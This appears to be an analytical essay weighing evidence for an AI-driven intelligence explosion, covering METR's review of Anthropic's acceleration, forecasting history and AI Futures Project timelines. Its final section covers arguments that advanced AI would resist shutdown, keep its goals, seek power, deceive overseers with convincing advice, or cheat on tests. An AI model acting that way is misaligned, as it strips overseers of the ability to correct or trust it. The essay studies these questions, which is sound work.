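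In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. The ratio was below one before June. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began keeping count in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal. Agent-workdays measure running time rather than research output, so they include time spent on ideas that lead nowhere.

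Use of the agents had grown in every kind of research activity, but high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, Astra, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips running experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number used for experiments on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting for chips, and that compute was scarce at OpenAI even before machines did most of the research. One week of data from one company is not enough to show how far extra thinking could replace experiments.

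### The gap between tests and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses such records to argue against using the time horizon as a guide to research. In November OpenAI published an update on how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, and Google had published a similar chart. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's tests give 80% horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

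METR's own caveats explain part of the gap. An expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time a newcomer would. OpenAI also estimates how long a task would take a person, whereas METR mostly times people doing it. But Naam is right that a tenfold difference does not fully explain a 33-fold gap.

If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, it would only cause a delay of about 20 months. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, and scores have recently risen by 15 points a year. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October than would be expected from the tests.

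That evidence is weakened by researchers choosing what to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same nominal length, so the success rate may hardly change even though the agents are doing much more. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out the messiness of real work. Naam's figures also measure how reliably agents finish a task, but an agent that fails often can still help a researcher if its work is quick to check and correct. The figures are good evidence against treating a twelve-hour horizon as twelve hours of a researcher's work, but weaker evidence about how fast the companies are progressing.

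### How fast Anthropic is progressing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the best available measurement of progress itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to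 2.9.

The scores included three unreleased models that were better than any public model, which helps explain why Epoch's index of public models showed no such doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these had sustained it. The staff METR interviewed said that AI still worked mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but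 METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A twelvefold gain for each person would be hard to reconcile with a company that had only doubled its pace, unless the company was held back mainly by things other than staff time.

The acceleration can be interpreted in other ways. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This is compatible with METR's statement about training compute, since companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff. METR also noted that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its index covers tasks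 that are easy to check.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

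Anthropic had been more cautious in September. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is compatible with METR's conclusion. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.6, well short of doubling it.

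Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company did not believe its models had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

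### What a self-sustaining loop would look like

A company can double its pace of progress without a self-sustaining loop. METR found that Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though its growth had not sped up. If that growth stopped, the pace of progress might fall back, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up.

METR's central figures probably fall short of that. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, research effort has to rise about 2.2-fold to make progress 1.6 times as fast. That is close to the twofold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which fell short of the threshold even with the higher estimate of algorithmic progress. But that calculation averaged the gain over more than a year, and METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing. METR also saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months,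 though it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in this.

Another year of data might not show whether Anthropic's progress is continuing to accelerate. At 1.9 times the old pace, the company makes what used to be a year's progress every 6.3 months. If that interval stayed the same, Anthropic would make 1.9 years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in each of the next two years. If each interval were 10% shorter than the last, the company would make 2.0 years' worth in the first year and about 2.5 in the second. All of these figures lie within METR's present confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

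A company could learn more by randomly assigning research teams to either its newest model or the previous one, giving them equal compute, and comparing how much each group improved the company's training methods. This would measure how much a gain in capability adds to research, the quantity for which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence. If the effect exceeded the threshold, and did so again with the next model while compute and staff stayed fixed, that would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop. If the effect shrank with each new model, the loop would be weakening, even if the company's total output of code and experiments was still rising.

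## Forecasts, surveys and studies of believers

Few people can examine the internal data that METR saw at Anthropic, so most judge the likelihood claim partly by what informed people expect. Bayes' theorem shows when they should. Let $E$ be the claim that an intelligence explosion is coming, and $B$ the fact that a particular expert predicts one. Then

$$\frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(\text{not } E \mid B)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(B \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

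The last fraction measures how much the prediction should change the odds. Suppose a careful forecaster would predict an explosion with probability 0.6 if one were coming and 0.3 if not. The prediction then doubles the odds, so someone who started at 20% should move to 33%. An enthusiast who would predict an explosion with probability 0.95 in either case should not change anyone's estimate. A second careful forecaster's prediction doubles the odds again if she reached her view independently, but adds nothing if she merely took it from the first one's report.

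Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Old forecasts give some idea of how readily experts predict thinking machines when none are about to arrive. Critics who study the believers are, in effect, also trying to estimate how likely people would be to believe in a singularity if none were coming, because they look for other causes of the belief.

### The early forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier worked at the Singularity Institute, reviewed the history of AI forecasting for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to find out whether past hype is a reason to distrust present forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field, traced many famous predictions to their original sources, and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years,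 but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Good's forecasts belong to the same period. In 1970, for example, he predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of the best-known examples are less damning in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of manual work, problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence. This is a little generous, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other work.

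In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, would reach genius level a few months later, and would soon have "incalculable" powers. People still cite this forecast of an intelligence explosion as typical of the era, but Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. Darrach also got Alan Turing's name wrong, and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon.

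Some of the real over-optimism came from a belief about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers thought that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would understand the core of human intellectual behaviour. When a computer beat the world champion in 1997, it was no closer to holding a conversation. Simon had got the date wrong, but his colleagues had also misjudged what the milestone would mean. That second mistake is harder to spot in advance, and present-day forecasters could make it about programming.

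After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts and found only three from between 1971 and 1992. So although many of the field's founders promised thinking machines in twenty years, AI researchers have not always done so. In 1984 some of the founders' successors, remembering the embarrassment, coined the term "AI winter" to warn against repeating it. The founders' failure is good evidence against trusting confident pioneers of a new field, but it is weaker evidence than several independent failures would be, because the founders knew each other and relied on similar methods.

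Muehlhauser was also surprised by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI in a 1965 report. He had expected little from Dreyfus's criticisms but found them largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similarly suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That describes modern neural networks fairly well, and a reader in 1965 could have learned more from Dreyfus's and Shannon's reasons than from anyone's predicted dates.

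### Who answers the surveys

Surveys can avoid the bias towards people who like making predictions. Most early AI papers gave no timelines, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less motive to write about timing. In the earliest survey he found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. Of the respondents, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so nearly three-fifths of them were too optimistic. But the largest group was right, so the famous quotations are a poor guide to what computer scientists expected.

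The collection of published forecasts is much less representative. Of its 65 predictions of human-level AI, 46 come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s (18), and people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). Contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser argued against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in these data. His criticism is more credible because the evidence came from his own former colleagues.

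Later surveys had a similar problem. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom relied on expert surveys for his view that human-level machines would probably exist by mid-century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that people who take the subject seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. They report that the more recent survey had a 31% response rate and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller had acknowledged the selection problem.

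A low response rate can make a survey's result very uncertain. If half of the 31% who replied expected human-level AI by a certain date, they would make up 15.5% of everyone invited to take the survey. The other 69% might all have disagreed or all have agreed, so the true share could be anywhere from 15.5% to 84.5%. The researchers can narrow this range only by assuming something about the people who did not reply.

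Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, go further and think singularity ideas were so common among AI researchers that the surveys partly measured belief in those ideas. They also think Bostrom's use of the results made the ideas look scientifically respectable. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many respondents held such views or whether those people gave earlier dates.

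A survey about dates also covers only part of the likelihood claim. To find out what researchers think of Good's argument, a survey needs questions about the feedback loop and, ideally, about which step, if any, they reject.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Forecasts with a published model are easier to check. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent. The group has since revised its forecasts repeatedly.

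| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028, though 2027 is his single most likely year |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the group's forecasters think it likely to arrive in 2027 |

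An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The second definition compares the machines with a whole team, so it avoids the gap Good leaves in his argument by comparing his machine with one person at a time.

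Even in 2025, the AI 2027 scenario was faster than the team behind it expected. One of them wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and suggested reading the scenario as what an 80th-percentile fast outcome might look like. By the time the group published a new model that December, Kokotajlo's own estimate had moved only from 2028 to around 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay from 2027 to the 2030s, which counts from the year of the scenario rather than from his earlier estimate. The group's modelling changed more than his estimate did. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

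Three months later the dates moved forward again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited newer models and a shorter doubling time for METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo now put at four months instead of five and a half. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation, the lower requirement saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. So perhaps a third of the change in his date came from a new judgement about how capable an automated coder must be, and the rest came mostly from measurements.

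In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that this judgement had little support. They wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The early researchers had the same problem with chess. The group therefore began to extrapolate two other quantities, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

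The November update followed METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up that progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

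They reached these dates in several ways:

- A straight-line projection of how good AI is at judging research gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty.
- Anthropic's figures for the share of its research at each level of automation pointed to late 2027.
- Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028.
- The group's main model, restricted to the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

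The similar dates support each other less than they seem to, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, and the forecasters name the METR report as their largest single influence. METR described its estimate of AI's share of the speed-up as a guess. If that estimate is too high, several of the methods would be wrong at once.

The February 2027 figure has another weakness. Suppose a model produces 10,000 possible histories and only 400 match what happened. Keeping only those 400 makes sense if the model is sound and the world turned out to be one of its unusual cases, but if the model is wrong, they may match for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to the following year. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the error in their model but could not reach a strong conclusion. They also got a later date when they required the histories they kept to match a smaller speed-up, of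 1.2 times, in May.

The second method is easy to imitate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from 1% in March, with only high-level human supervision. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in November 2027. But extending the line this way assumes that the last tenth of the work is no harder to automate than the first, and researchers naturally hand over the easiest tasks first.

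Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already expected rapid progress, drew weaker conclusions from the same report. He wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was less than 50% likely, though not far below, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought the news should have surprised fewer people. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

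Some of the best-informed forecasters have recently been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overshot a year earlier, though not by enough to change their outlook much. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on tests of AI, so the short-term forecasts are a partial check on the long-term ones. One year in each direction is too short a record to show whether either group is biased.

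The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will soon be tested, unless companies or governments slow AI development. The project wants them to, and it made the forecast partly to keep it from coming true. If they did slow development, nobody could tell afterwards whether the 2027 date had been right.

### Twenty-two authors in September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent recent statement about an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the three company executives signed in a personal capacity.

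They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and focus on one that comes from software alone. They conclude, more cautiously than Good, that an explosion is possible but that the evidence for it is preliminary, sometimes mixed and in places indirect. They also say that productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed to start one, though the newest systems are probably approaching it. The main text gives no probability for the explosion itself.

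The paper takes its central estimates of the return to research, between 1.2 and 1.9, from a study of three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, the return stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The weak point is the assumption that the return would stay at these levels. Tom Davidson, a co-author, had earlier built a model with Tom Houlden in which the return falls steadily as software approaches its limits.

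To support the idea that extra researchers would matter, Chan and colleagues write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that ten times as many would speed progress up dramatically. If the formula for research effort gives labour and compute equal weight and assumes that neither can easily replace the other ($\sigma = 0.5$), cutting labour to a tenth while compute stays fixed leaves 18% of the original effort. Multiplying labour by ten raises effort by only 82%.

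The authors acknowledge other obstacles. They consider the evidence on compute mixed, and say they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate. A large training run can take three months or more, and it is unclear how far companies could avoid such runs by improving an existing model. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. Models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check the answers, but in biology checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

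The paper relies heavily on earlier models, including one by Cunningham and colleagues for the claim that the threshold is near. Davidson and Daniel Eth, two of the paper's authors, wrote some of that work. A reader who has already taken those models into account should not count them again just because famous scientists find them persuasive. The 22 signatures do show that the argument has spread beyond a small movement. Pachocki and Clark, who could also draw on knowledge of unpublished systems, put their names to the statement that the threshold had not yet been reached.

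The lack of dissent among the people listed also does not show how common dissent is elsewhere, because people who agree to write a paper together have usually agreed on its message first. Yann LeCun, whom journalists usually group with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

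### Religion, science fiction and ideology

Many critics have tried to explain belief in a singularity instead of testing it. Floridi called it a church. Fisher and Severini list several writers, including Selmer Bringsjord, who accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for religious argument. Some of Kurzweil's claims do sound religious. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He also extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and expects intelligence to eventually saturate the universe.

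According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that optimism about AI and the transhumanism it supports rest less on science than on an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a second wave of eugenics. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The connection with eugenics has some basis, since Good's 1962 essay suggested that specially bred men and women might remove a ceiling on machine intelligence.

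In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) argues that science fiction novels gave generations of engineers their goals, that companies profit from overpromising, and that ideas of superintelligence serve "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". He describes the singularity as a merging of biological and machine intelligence in a benevolent joint evolution. This resembles Kurzweil's version but not Good's, in which machines leave people behind, or Vinge's, in which the result may be terrible.

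None of this refutes the likelihood claim. The astronomer Johannes Kepler thought that the Sun, the fixed stars and the space between them mirrored the Holy Trinity, but he was still right that the planets move in ellipses. In Bayes' theorem, a good psychological explanation of a belief raises $P(B \mid \text{not } E)$, because it shows that people would hold the belief even if it were false. The believers' opinion then counts for less, but the explanation can only move the ratio $P(B \mid E)/P(B \mid \text{not } E)$ back towards 1. At most, this returns a reader to the odds she had before she heard the opinion, and she would need evidence about machines to go lower.

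The criticism is stronger when an argument depends on the suspect premise. Bostrom holds that a radical transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Kurzweil says it is inevitable, and his added certainty comes from his belief that the universe has a direction. Without that belief, he has only a set of trends that may not continue. Fisher and Severini find a secular version of the same belief in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has described technological progress as "unstoppable". Good's argument does not rely on such a belief. It does rely on an unsupported assumption that gains continue from one machine to the next, but studying his beliefs could not show whether that assumption is true.

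Fisher and Severini also apply their analysis to sceptics, which makes it fairer than most. They think both sides depend on assumptions about history that nobody can prove. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production to a "Law of Acceleration", and expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, prefers S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%. Modis had called the forecast notional, but it shows that an S-curve with the wrong ceiling can mislead as badly as an exponential.

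Hinton has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI is one of temperament, and attributed his own worries to being "mildly depressed". He was talking about whether AI will turn out well, and temperament probably matters more there than in a forecast about software. Fisher and Severini conclude that even the path of technological growth is beyond scientific proof. That is true of the very long run but too strong for the next few years, because researchers can check whether AI systems improve faster as they take over more of the research, and METR has begun to do so.

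They present one disagreement as partly philosophical, but it has already become more empirical. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that machines without good information about the right outcome will learn from human behaviour and so do no better than people. In mathematics and programming, this limit no longer applies to models that learn from their own checked attempts. His argument may still hold for management or diplomacy, where nobody can quickly mark an answer right or wrong.

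In a literary reading, *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) treats Bostrom and Floridi as tellers of rival stories, like the two schools of geologists who explained the Earth's history by slow change or by sudden catastrophes. Bostrom's explosion is a catastrophe story, while Floridi's warning that growth curves may flatten belongs with the gradualists. The comparison is useful partly because, in the geologists' dispute, a preference for one kind of story was no guide to what had happened. Geologists long dismissed catastrophes as sensational, but after they found an asteroid's debris and crater, most came to accept that it had helped to kill the dinosaurs.

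The charge that belief in the singularity is religious can be tested by looking at how forecasters revise their dates. A sect whose prophecy fails often postpones the date and changes nothing else. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 and gave its reasons each time, as people do when they respond to evidence. Its latest date could still be wrong, and a forecast that moves by a year or more within a few months should carry a wide margin of error.

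### Who profits from the claims

Many of the people who now predict an intelligence explosion work for companies that would sell the results. Anthropic, which says AI is speeding up its own research, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR examined it, ETV Bharat reports. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the share sale could be the largest ever. A company in that position would like investors to believe that its progress is accelerating whether or not it is, so its own claim of acceleration is weak evidence. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it already expected progress to accelerate, and METR reached its conclusions independently.

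A developer's warning that its product might escape control should count for more than a boast about speed. Such warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation, so the developer is usually speaking against its own interest. The AI investor Marc Andreessen disagrees. Fisher and Severini quote his suspicion that some executives warn of disaster because they want rules that would protect a cartel of approved companies from new competitors. He may be right about some of them, but one would expect an investor in those competitors to say this whether or not it was true.

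Statements that lower expectations are the most credible. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to understate what its models can do, though a company might do so to avoid triggering its own safety rules.

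Sceptics have interests too, even when no money is involved. Modis believes he has fitted more S-curves than anyone else in history, and he would have a lot to retract if growth showed no sign of levelling off. Researchers known for their work on the limits of present systems also have reputations at stake. Forecasters who want a pause in AI development have a reason to prefer early dates, which makes the AI Futures Project's move to later dates in 2025 more informative than its return to 2027.

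The people with the most to gain from the claims also have the best evidence. Hinton left Google in 2023 and can speak more freely than an employee, but he no longer sees a large company's unreleased models. METR is funded by donations but depends on AI companies for access. Outsiders cannot see what Anthropic redacted, so those who accept METR's conclusion are relying largely on METR's judgement.

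## Evidence on whether superior machines would dominate people

The domination claim holds if superior intelligence gives machines power over people, if the machines' aims conflict with human ones, and if people cannot correct this in time. Good dealt with all three conditions in one clause, his proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. But the proviso is circular unless the machine's aims are already good. A treacherous ultraintelligent machine is about as likely as a docile one to give convincing advice, so such advice is very weak evidence of docility.

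People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, such as a mathematical proof, and this would help them check parts of the machine's advice on how to control it. But a method for controlling a machine cleverer than its owners has to work against actions the owners haven't thought of, and that is the hardest part to check. Any assurance about the machine's aims therefore has to come from something other than checking its advice.

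### Different goals, similar means

Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Humans care about loyalty and reputation because they are a social species, but an artificial mind need not care about either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the thesis as an answer to anyone who thinks an intelligent machine must be moral, but objects that people then treat a hostile machine as likely merely because it is possible. The objection is fair, and it resembles Floridi's complaint about the word "could". Orthogonality removes one reason to trust the machines, but it does not show how probable a conflict is.

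The usual argument for a conflict is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a system with a harmless goal may act harmfully. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if somebody destroys it or changes its goal, and more if it has more metal and energy, so it has reason to protect itself, keep its goal and acquire resources. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. He included a drive towards self-improvement. This bears on Good's selfish machine, which refuses to design its replacement. The paperclip machine would willingly design its replacement if the replacement had the same goal.

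Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this argument conflates claims of very different strength. Few people dispute that power would help agents with many different goals. The claim that such agents would pursue power is stronger, and the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger still. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying every rival, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

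The machine's chances of success matter as well. Suppose it can get a share $c$ of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything if it seizes power, and nothing if it tries and fails. Trying is the better choice only if the probability of success is greater than $c$, so a machine that gets 80% of what it wants through cooperation should not try unless it is more than 80% sure of winning. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument is thus stronger for Good's ultraintelligent machine than for any present system.

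### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a paper whose conference version appeared in 2021, turned part of this argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state $s$ as

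$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*$ is the total discounted reward that the best possible plan collects from $s$ onwards, and $R(s)$ is the reward for $s$ itself. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the reward functions the agent might have. A state has more power if an agent starting there can do well on many different goals.

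Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. After a shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 1/2. In a hallway that leads to three rooms, the agent can settle in whichever room has the highest reward. The largest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the hallway has more power. A very patient agent choosing between shutdown and the hallway will prefer shutdown only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than every room, which happens one time in four with three rooms and one time in a hundred with 99.

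The theorem extends beyond this example to any beliefs about the rewards. If one move opens up at least the same range of options as another, and the agent can reach neither set of options by any other move, then at least as many of the possible ways of swapping rewards among the states favour the first move as favour the second. In this sense, most goals favour staying switched on. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their appendix shows that the link with power is looser than the title suggests, because a move towards a more powerful state can be a detour and so need not be optimal more often.

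The original proof assumes a perfect planner. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing a system's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. But according to Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction applies to a trained system only insofar as the system pursues the reward its developers used in training, rather than some other goal it may have learned.

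Thorstad objects to the way the argument counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with an enormous network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so engineers could remove the danger by telling their machines about the sheep-counting states. A sensible agent would more likely regard all these states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. As with Chalmers's scale of intelligence, the result depends on how someone chooses to divide up the world.

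Thorstad also denies that swapping rewards shows how a particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Someone could swap those values on paper, or list a hundred other crimes he might commit against her, but he would still be harmless because of his upbringing rather than by luck. A machine's goals likewise come from training, which doesn't pick them at random.

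This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but training could favour dangerous goals as easily as safe ones. If developers reward a system for high test scores, they may get one that pursues high scores even by cheating. The theorem would then become relevant again, because access to more computers and files would help that system too.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical reply from 2024, also starts with an agent whose desires are random. He finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, keep the desires it has, and favour choices that preserve its options. But he argues that disempowering humanity might not preserve options, since it would leave fewer other agents to deal with. Whether the bias towards preserving options favours conflict therefore depends on the choice the machine faces. His result gives only weak support to Bostrom's view that existential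 catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

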